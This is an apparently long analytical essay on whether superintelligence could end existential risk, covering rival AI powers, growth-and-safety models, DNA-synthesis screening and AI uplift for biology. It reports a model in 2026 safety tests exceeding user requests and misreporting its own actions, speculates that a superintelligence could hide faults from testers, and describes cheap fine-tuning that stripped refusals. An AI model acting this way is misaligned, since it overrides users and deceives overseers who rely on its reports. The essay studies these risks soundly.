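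Nielsen argues that people cannot have the benefits of deep scientific understanding without the dangers. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would quickly make discoveries that people might have taken centuries to make, or might never have made, and it would reduce the skill needed to use them. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and police reportedly found that it had enough sarin to kill over four million people, yet its attacks had only limited success. A similar group with a superintelligence would have the equivalent of a team of brilliant scientific advisers.

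Aligning AI systems to refuse dangerous requests achieves little if people can go to another system that will help. Nielsen imagines a cultist who asks a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Nielsen agrees that companies have had some success in training chatbots to turn down dangerous requests, but armed forces and many open-source developers are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds dangerous truths from them. Refusals are also easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build, because understanding reality is a clear goal that developers can test against the world, while people have to agree on what a system should refuse to reveal.

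Nielsen argues that alignment research reduces some risks but also makes AI easier to develop commercially, which brings dangerous capabilities closer. The market pays for this kind of safety work but not for work to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, so too little of the latter gets done. He also doesn't think making people more intelligent would end the danger, because more capable people would find the same recipes for dangerous technologies.

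He takes seriously the reply that society has always dealt with problems as they arose, and would have superintelligence to help it do so. He expects this to work well at first, but doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden jump in capabilities, since even experts can be badly wrong about future technology. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

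The effect of faster research on risk depends on how long defences take to deploy. Suppose that researchers need nine years to find an antidote to each new danger, that deploying it takes another year, and that the danger carries a constant yearly risk until then. If a superintelligence makes all research a hundred times faster, each danger lasts about thirteen months instead of ten years, but new dangers appear a hundred times as often, so the yearly risk is about eleven times higher. But if the number of dangerous technologies is finite, humanity gets through them all in a hundredth of the time, and the total risk is about a ninth of what it would have been.

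This calculation favours superintelligence, because it assumes that every danger has an antidote and that attackers don't become more capable. If AI's help to attackers raised the yearly risk from each danger to more than about nine times its former level, the advantage of speed would disappear. Nielsen's case is strongest on this point, because he expects superintelligence to make attackers much more competent.

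### Leaving dangerous research alone

One reader of Nielsen's essay suggested that developers could align AI to a principle such as "don't develop technologies which our human institutions cannot keep up with". A system much better than people at predicting consequences should be good at recognizing such technologies. People have sometimes recognized them on their own. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and many of the scientists working towards mirror life publicly abandoned it once they understood the danger. A superintelligence might also have foreseen the harm from CFCs, which people missed.

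If AI did most of the world's research, it could work on vaccines first and leave some subjects alone. Bostrom's example of a subject to leave alone is using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. A superintelligence could also delay a discovery until the defence against it was ready.

But one system's restraint does not stop the others from causing harm. Either every capable system has to follow the principle, or those that follow it must be able to stop the rest. Alignment alone does not give a system power over other people's computers. So Nielsen's argument shows that an aligned superintelligence is not enough to end the danger if anyone can get an unrestricted one, but it does not show that a superintelligence strong enough to prevent such access would fail.

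His charge against alignment researchers is harder to assess. If poor alignment would stop companies from building superintelligence, progress on alignment brings the danger closer. If companies would go ahead anyway, less alignment research would make superintelligence more likely to kill everyone without much delaying it.

### Superintelligences with rival masters

Suppose the United States and China each solve the alignment problem and build a superintelligence that does exactly what its government wants. The two governments would still have all their old disputes, and each would have far better advice on how to win them.

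Superintelligence could make war more tempting. Bostrom notes that advances in remote sensing, drones and AI already threaten the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, especially for countries with small or unsophisticated arsenals. A superintelligence that could locate every missile submarine would make what he calls a "safe first strike" possible.

Rival governments share some interests. None of them wants a cult to release a plague, so each could use its superintelligence to police its own territory. The powers might then be fairly safe from terrorists but still a danger to one another. Each additional power would add to the risk. If there were ten, and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.1% a year, and humanity's chance of survival would halve every 690 years. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a million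 years, each of the ten would have to keep its risk of starting a catastrophe below about one in 14 million a year.

Superintelligences might be much better than governments at reaching agreements. They could inspect each other's code, or jointly build a new system to enforce a treaty. The result would be close to a singleton, a power without rivals. *God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the politics and technology magazine Palladium, argues that no singleton could hold together, because minds and states are united only while they pursue narrow goals against outside resistance. It argues that a singleton would begin to divide as the parts it had created for different purposes competed for space and resources, and sometimes went to war.

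The essay adds a mathematical argument. Two AI systems might cooperate reliably if each could prove from the other's code that the other would cooperate too. But theorems by Gödel, Löb and others limit what a formal system can prove about itself, and MIRI's long search for a design with provably stable goals failed.

The historical argument is somewhat persuasive, but all its examples are people and human institutions, which cannot compare exact copies of their aims or restore a corrupted copy from a backup. The mathematical argument is weaker, because a system can be very reliable without a proof. Nobody has proved that an airliner will never crash, but flying is still very safe. Rival superintelligences would need to trust each other enough to keep the yearly risk tiny, and nobody knows whether they could. Governments would also have to trust their systems to negotiate for them, at a time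 when the first side to attack might win everything.

### If attack keeps the advantage

Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls "differential technological development". But he says this policy alone cannot solve some lasting vulnerabilities, where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where destruction still has the advantage at technological maturity. He doesn't say that all vulnerabilities are like this, or estimate how many are.

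A superintelligence would face the same limit, because it could reach technological maturity sooner but could not go much further. Nielsen likewise expects superintelligence to remain subject to physics, biology, economics and the limits of computation. For example, a superintelligence could not build a shield to protect a city from a hydrogen bomb exploding inside it if no such shield is possible.

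A superintelligence could still stop people from setting off the bomb. Bostrom thinks preventive policing and global governance would together be enough to stabilize most vulnerabilities of this kind, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at both. But it would then be protecting people by controlling what they do, rather than by inventing a cure for every danger, as in the appealing picture of an AI scientist.

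A defender with inferior technology might also win by having far more resources. If it cost a thousand dollars to counter every dollar spent on attack, a defender who controlled the rest of the world's resources would still win as long as the attackers had less than about a thousandth of the total. If it cost a million dollars, the attackers would have to be limited to about a millionth, which in today's world economy is roughly $100 million a year. Many groups could raise that much. Having more resources wouldn't help at all if a single attack destroyed everything before the defender could respond.

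### Dangers of spreading through space

Settling space would protect humanity against many local disasters, since a bomb on Earth cannot kill anyone on Mars, but it would also create new dangers.

Fast spacecraft could be extremely destructive weapons. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as about 100,000 megatons of TNT, some 7,000 times the yield of Castle Bravo. A civilization that could send people to the nearest star within a lifetime could therefore devastate a planet.

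Policing would become harder too. News from the nearest star takes more than four years to reach Earth, and any response takes at least as long to get back. If settlers there began to build a weapon or an unaligned AI, nobody on Earth would know in time to stop them.

Settling more places makes people safer from asteroids, but it increases the danger they pose to one another, because a threat that can spread has more places to begin. Suppose that each of 10,000 settlements has a one in a million chance per year of producing a hostile AI that goes on to destroy all the others. The total risk is then about 1% a year, and humanity's chance of survival halves every 69 years.

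A superintelligence could deal with this by sending a copy of itself with every group of settlers. The copies would have to keep agreeing on what to prevent for as long as the settlements lasted, despite slow communication. That would be much harder than keeping copies in a few data centres on Earth in agreement. Distance also gives some protection, because an attack takes time to arrive. In the extremely long run, the expansion of the universe will carry distant galaxies out of each other's reach, so no single disaster could then destroy every settlement. Until then, the safety of spreading through space would depend on the copies sent with the settlers.

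### The protector as the catastrophe

An AI that can stop any state or individual from destroying the world can probably also stop them from changing how the world is governed. Bostrom warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest took control, the regime might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Ord counts an inescapable global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so an AI that imposed one would cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

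Today even dictators need soldiers and workers. Bostrom suggests that if a centralized AI police force could put down any revolt and robots could do all the work, a ruler who wanted more resources might be willing to kill a large part of the population. He adds that the same technology would probably weaken this motive, since the ruler could stay in power without killing people and could easily support them. This makes mass murder less likely, but the ruler would still have no reason to give up power.

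A well-meaning protector could also do lasting harm. Its builders would have to tell it what is worth protecting, and they might get this wrong. Palladium observes that Americans still value liberty, but the concept has become much less clear since the eighteenth century, partly because of its own success. People deal with such changes by revising their values. A protector with fixed values could not do this, while one that revised its values might eventually stop caring about the people it was meant to protect.

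The most promising reply is to give the protector the narrow task of preventing existential catastrophes and have it otherwise leave existing institutions alone. Bostrom's case for stronger governance is similarly narrow. It supports the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to resolve international conflicts that could end in devastation, but not to make states cooperate on everything else. The builders could also require several independent parties to approve the protector's actions. But if ten governments had to agree, any one of them could block it during an attack.

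Even a protector with a narrow task raises the problem of who can switch it off. If people can, anyone who wants to destroy or rule the world has a reason to switch it off first, but if nobody can, nobody can correct a mistake in its aims. MIRI's plan for an AI that only buys time makes it less important to get those aims exactly right, because people would later decide what comes next, but it would also leave them to deal with any permanent vulnerabilities. A protector meant to keep humanity safe for a billion years would have to get almost everything right from the beginning.

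If Palladium is right that every singleton eventually falls apart, neither a global tyranny nor a global police force would last forever. If AI can keep an institution's aims stable for millions of years, either could last that long. So any evidence that superintelligence could protect humanity permanently is also evidence that it could oppress humanity permanently.

### The risk of getting there

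A superintelligence that could protect humanity perfectly would be useless if humanity died in the attempt to build it. If the attempt carries a one-time 10% risk of extinction, that equals the risk from waiting about 47 years at 0.22% a year. This comparison is still too favourable to building superintelligence soon, because the 0.22% includes the risk from unaligned AI. Without that share, the risk from waiting would take well over a century to reach 10%.

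Waiting is also more attractive if alignment research is making progress. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. He calls these estimates very uncertain. But if other dangers add only 0.22 percentage points a year, research could progress at a quarter of the rate he guessed and waiting would still reduce the total risk.

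Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is far more impatient because he counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. On these assumptions, launching it immediately is better for them than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If waiting would make it safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be prepared to slow down before full deployment, though he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations and ignores what most living people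 want. He doubts that they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe to live to 1,000. He also thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

The best time to launch a superintelligence depends heavily on whose interests count. In Bostrom's model, each year of waiting exposes people to a 2.5% risk of death, mostly from ageing and disease, about eleven times the 0.22% risk to humanity as a whole. Suppose that launching today carries a 50% risk and that this risk falls by a tenth each year. By his simplest formula, people alive now do best to launch after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and who expects an aligned superintelligence to remove all later risk, should wait about 30 years,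 until the risk has fallen to 2%.

In practice, nobody knows the risk of launching a particular system, so developers have to rely on tests. Bostrom also models such tests, assuming that a system's chance of failing each one equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 10% risk would pass five in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 1% risk would do so 95% of the time. Such tests would catch most of the very dangerous systems, but passing them would be weak evidence that a system was safe enough to put in charge of the world.

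In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after researchers raised safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In safety tests, the model could go beyond what its user had asked for and misreport its own actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

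The company found these problems and acted on them, which is reassuring, but a protector could not be allowed to have such faults, since an AI that enforces a treaty must stay within its authority and report honestly on what it does. GPT-6.1 Astra was also far from a superintelligence, which might be able to hide such faults from its testers. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined others in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The scrapped release also gives some support to Nielsen's charge, because OpenAI would probably have released the model on schedule if it had been better at alignment.

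Bostrom proposes a late pause to address the danger of the transition. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks and months after a system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. A leading developer could use its head start to pause without new laws or treaties, but he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead. A longer pause would require its competitors to stop as well, and he worries that governments might enforce it badly, drive the work into secret projects, or never lift it.

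## Whether wealth and safety spending can drive risk down

Delaying superintelligence would be easier to accept if the world became safer in the meantime. Economic growth might make it safer. Countries often pollute more as they industrialize, then clean up once they are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. Economists call this rise and fall an "environmental Kuznets curve". Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) that existential risk could follow a similar curve.

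### Aschenbrenner's growth model

Aschenbrenner imagines an economy with two sectors. One produces ordinary consumption, and the other produces safety goods, such as pollution controls, laboratory protection and locks that prevent the accidental use of nuclear weapons. Each sector employs workers, who make the goods, and scientists, whose discoveries make the workers more productive. The yearly risk of existential catastrophe is

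δ·C^ε·H^(−β)

Here C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, and δ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. If ε is 0.4, for example, a 1% rise in consumption raises the yearly risk by about 0.4% of its current level.

If a society always devotes the same share of its people to safety, both sectors grow at the same rate. Risk then shrinks towards zero if β is larger than ε, and grows without limit if ε is larger. Aschenbrenner suspects that ε is larger, because risk seems to have risen a great deal over the past century even though people probably spend a larger share of their income on safety than they used to. He says he found no good data on this spending.

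Even if ε is larger, people can escape by moving from the consumption sector to the safety sector, and growing wealth gives them a selfish reason to do so. Extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, and they would lose more by dying because their lives are better. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones values a year of life for an average American at about six times a year's consumption. Under one standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the ratio would be 13 if Americans were twice as rich and 69 if they were ten times as rich.

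Economists describe this loss of value with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. Aschenbrenner shows that when ε is larger than β, humanity can survive in the long run only if γ is above 1. Most empirical estimates of γ are above 1.

The total of all future risk stays finite if yearly risk keeps falling at a steady rate. In this model, that requires β times the growth rate of safety goods to exceed ε times the growth rate of consumption by a margin that never shrinks to zero.

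Aschenbrenner uses an ε of 0.4, a β of 0.3 and a current risk of 0.1% a year as illustrations. Suppose that both sectors grow eightfold over the next century. After that, people put most of their new wealth into safety, so consumption only doubles each century while the output of safety goods grows sixteenfold:

| Years from now | Consumption (today = 1) | Safety goods (today = 1) | Yearly risk |
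|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.100% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 0.123% |
| 200 | 16 | 128 | 0.071% |
| 300 | 32 | 2,048 | 0.041% |
| 400 | 64 | 32,768 | 0.023% |

If the later pattern continued forever, humanity would have about a 72% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If both sectors instead kept growing eightfold each century, humanity would have about a 3% chance of lasting a thousand years.

The model also has a hopeless case, in which risk keeps growing even when almost everyone works on safety. This happens when ε is too much larger than β. Population growth provides more scientists, but it also makes the economy larger, which raises risk whenever ε is larger than β. How much larger ε can be depends on how much richer each person becomes, in the long run, when the population grows by 1%. Estimates range from 0.5% to 2%, and at 0.5%, ε can be at most 1.5 times β. Aschenbrenner's illustrative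 values are within this limit, but they would exceed it if β were 0.26 instead of 0.3. Nobody has measured either exponent, and he considers the hopeless case "surprisingly possible".

### Thorstad's objections

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but doubts that it succeeds. He points out that people who think existential risk is high mostly fear AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as technology advances, whether or not people consume more. A result about consumption may not hold for technology, which in the model makes both sectors more productive.

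The post *existential risk and growth deep dive 3* replies that ideas in a research paper do no direct damage until somebody uses them. That is reasonable for nuclear weapons, which take a large industry to build, but much less convincing for engineered viruses. An attacker with the right knowledge might need only a small laboratory, so total consumption would be a poor guide to the danger.

Thorstad also argues that safety technologies can themselves be dangerous. Protecting the Earth fully from asteroids would require a way to deflect them, but Ord and others think developing one would be a mistake, because someone could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. This example matters little for the total risk, since Ord estimates the total natural risk at one in ten thousand per century, and humanity can do without deflection for now. The objection would be serious if work against the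 larger dangers had similar side effects. Such side effects would reduce β in Aschenbrenner's equation, and even a small reduction could make the case hopeless.

Thorstad's last objection is that the model assumes people spend the right amount on safety. A country that makes the world safer pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country would rather leave the work to others. Politicians who face an election soon also have little reason to prevent a disaster that may be centuries away. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the 2019 draft, said that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, no matter how rich their citizens are.

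### The later model

Aschenbrenner later revised the model with Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in their new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the yearly risk depend directly on technology:

δ·A^α·x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume. The policy choice x is the share of that possible consumption they allow themselves. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for precautions or banning dangerous products. If x stays the same, every advance in technology makes the world more dangerous.

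This answers Thorstad's objection that technology drives the risk, and it still produces an existential risk Kuznets curve. While people are poor, they accept new dangers in exchange for higher consumption, and risk falls once they are rich enough to make large sacrifices for safety. As before, long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer to the objection about dangerous safety technologies is weaker. They assume that β is larger than α, which means a society could always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. If this is false, they write, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Anyone who believes in permanent vulnerabilities would question this assumption, because spending can't produce a defence that is physically impossible.

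In the paper's simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Within about sixty years of the turning point, people must give up more than half of what they could consume to reduce the risk, although their actual consumption keeps growing.

The simulation assumes the best possible policy, so it doesn't address the objection that countries will spend too little. The paper's equations can show how much this matters. Suppose the world has twenty equal countries that each choose their own precautions and care only about their own people. Each country then bears the full cost of its precautions but counts only a twentieth of the benefit. With the same parameters as in the simulation, risk peaks more than a century later, at about 1.6% a year instead of 0.18%, and the chance of long-run survival is about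 2% instead of 65%. Growing wealth still makes risk fall eventually, but probably too late. So the argument from growth depends heavily on international cooperation, which Bostrom's semi-anarchic world lacks.

### Whether faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely. If each level of technology has its own yearly risk, faster progress means fewer years at the dangerous ones. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation would make catastrophe certain, because people would face today's dangers forever.

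This result is about state risk. If the danger comes instead from introducing new technologies (transition risk), stopping altogether is safest. Short of that, speed makes no difference when each technology carries a fixed risk. The authors say speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk. A passage from the newest version, quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth increases transition risk if running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous. The abstract of that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), still concludes that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

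The argument also concerns speeding up all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety depends instead on institutions that improve at their own pace, and faster technological progress reduces the chance of survival to zero. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models slowing one dangerous technology, AI, while safety work continues. During a pause in AI development, the danger from sudden jumps in capability stops, and the danger from existing systems shrinks as researchers learn more about safety. Such a pause could make the world safer even if general economic stagnation would not.

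### What Jones adds

Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for the benefits of AI. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. If γ is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the chance of extinction has reached 4%.

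The assumption that makes rich societies willing to pay for safety therefore also makes them unwilling to gamble on AI for more consumption. Jones considers an AI that instantly makes everyone infinitely rich. With γ at 2, people should accept at most a 7% one-time risk of extinction to get it. That limit rises to about 30% if the AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, because longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does.

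Ending the time of perils would be a similar benefit, because it would also lower each person's chance of dying. On Ord's estimates, the existential risk from everything except unaligned AI is about 0.08% a year. Suppose a successful AI removed this risk and raised growth from 2% to 10%, but did not otherwise extend lives. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the acceptable one-time risk would then rise from about 5% to about 9%. So even people who expect superintelligence to end the other dangers should demand fairly good odds of survival, unless they also expect it to cure many diseases. These figures rely on discounting the future, and giving future generations more weight could change them considerably.

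In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones's main case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over a decade and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

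Jones then varied the assumptions in ten million simulations. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these figures, so even selfish people would often have good reason to spend heavily.

Actual spending seems to be far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its income. They think this greatly understates the effort that matters in their model, because it leaves out regulatory costs and work aimed mainly at preventing smaller disasters. But even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, it would be only about 0.1% of world income. The pandemic suggests that people will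 make large sacrifices once they can see a danger, but by then it could be too late to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Jones's work also gives reason to doubt that spending could drive risk to zero. In Aschenbrenner's equation, enough safety goods can make the risk arbitrarily small, but in Jones's main case half of the risk remains however much people spend. He models a risk that humanity runs only once, so this does not make catastrophe inevitable. If some yearly risk had a similar minimum, however small, wealth could only delay catastrophe. The growth models assume, without giving evidence, that no such minimum exists.

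### Growing wiser

Sagan and Ord hope people will become wiser as well as richer. Sagan warned that humanity would destroy itself if it kept gaining "only power and not wisdom". Ord compares humanity to a young person who may mature, and hopes it will develop virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individual people stay much the same.

Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why this should happen or how it would reduce risk enough. Unity, for example, would give a world government twenty times as many people to care about as a country with 5% of the world's population has, and less than seven times as many as China or India. He therefore thinks unity would make safety at most twenty times as important as it is now to countries of that size or larger, which is far too little to end the time of perils. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than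 they are.

His point about unity is weaker than it looks. In the example with twenty countries, replacing them with a single planner makes safety exactly twenty times as important, which raises the chance of survival from about 2% to about 65%. If growing wealth is already pushing risk down, unity only has to make people act soon enough, rather than end the danger by itself.

Growth may also partly substitute for patience. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that making a society richer affects its safety policy in much the same way as making it care more about the future. Voters who would never make sacrifices for people a thousand years from now might still pay a lot to protect their own comfortable lives. Thorstad concedes that several virtues together might be enough, but he is right that nobody has shown humanity will acquire them.

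## Defences against engineered pandemics

Wealth and wisdom can lower risk only if there are defences worth paying for. Engineered disease is the hardest test for defences that need no superintelligence, because a pathogen copies itself. Destroying a second city with bombs takes a second bomb, but a single release of a contagious virus can reach every country. Stopping 99 out of 100 attacks would therefore be a great success against bombs but might still not be enough against engineered pandemics.

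In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Esvelt warned that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people might each be able to start a pandemic alone. In his plan, "delay" means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials away from them for as long as possible. "Detect" means monitoring that would notice any new pathogen, including one that nobody was looking for. "Defend" means equipping essential workers well enough to keep food, water and power flowing while the outbreak dies out. The plan relies less on vaccines, because a virus can spread worldwide before anyone has made enough doses.

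### Screening DNA orders

Building a virus from scratch requires the virus's genetic sequence and matching DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening can stop attackers who have to buy DNA, but not those who steal an existing sample, and it does not prevent natural outbreaks.

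The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, compared the DNA supply with more than 200 other points where someone could block an attack, such as the sale of laboratory equipment, and found none as promising. Its *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts only about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, some 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union. Free tools make checking sequences cheap. Checking customers costs more, but one study found that AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. In Britain, analysts estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent.

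Screening works poorly in practice. Many DNA synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily, but testers posing as customers have repeatedly obtained hazardous sequences from other companies, and IFP's own staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office without being asked any questions. IFP wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous orders in realistic tests. Its modelling suggests that raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, because attackers can easily find a company that doesn't screen, but that protection improves rapidly above 50 or 60%.

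A rough calculation shows that an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on what happens after a company refuses an order. If 80% of companies screen orders and 90% of those catch a dangerous one, an attacker who picks a company at random has a 28% chance of success. If companies only refuse the order and the attacker can keep trying, the chance rises to 81% after five attempts. If the police stop the attacker after the first refusal, it stays at 28%.

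IFP also hopes that uncertainty about which companies screen will deter attackers. It points to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which. The comparison is useful but probably too hopeful, since the threat of prison would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual as it does car thieves.

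In November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy on synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and report suspicious orders. Benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, and bills to include them are still before Congress.

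王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays experts' criticisms of the new US rules on synthetic DNA, made to the journal *Science*. Esvelt welcomed the policy but worried that attackers could evade it by splitting purchases among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it covers only new benchtop machines, leaving many older ones in use. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements may spread even without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers.

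### How much AI helps attackers

In a 2014 book cited by Clancy, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the difficulty of the laboratory work has held back biological weapons more than any shortage of ingredients. A chatbot that could teach this work to beginners would remove much of that protection.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work in biology. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus, using a harmless one. About half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without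 it (6.6%).

The AI group did better at some stages. About 69% of them grew human cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they generally got further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

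Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

The result may already be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of these (41%) succeeded. The chatbots had often given bad advice, so poor manual skill was clearly not the only obstacle, and 2026 models no longer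 make several of these mistakes. However, the 29 may have been the most capable participants, so better advice would not necessarily have given everyone a 41% chance.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) likewise warns against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. AI already helps a good deal with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A recent trial by the AI developer Reflection is less informative. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither of two models materially helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus, but the sample was small, one participant's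 result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

### What safeguards could achieve

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict who uses it, or leave dangerous material out of its training data. None of these is reliable alone. The makers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training it on 110 such viruses. Chan and colleagues also cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so their makers cannot withdraw them.

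The most detailed attempt to estimate what safeguards are worth is Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, either deliberately or by accident, and how this would change if AI gained particular abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

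| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition specified | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the last case, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This assumes that AI companies keep the most capable models closed and make them hard to trick, and that governments require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the estimates are judgements about a situation nobody has observed.

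Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a yearly risk of 1.5%. Yet the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed later in 2025 still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak. Those who took a second survey lowered their estimate to 0.2% after seeing the results of the laboratory trial. Passing a written test was probably a weaker sign of danger than the first panel had assumed.

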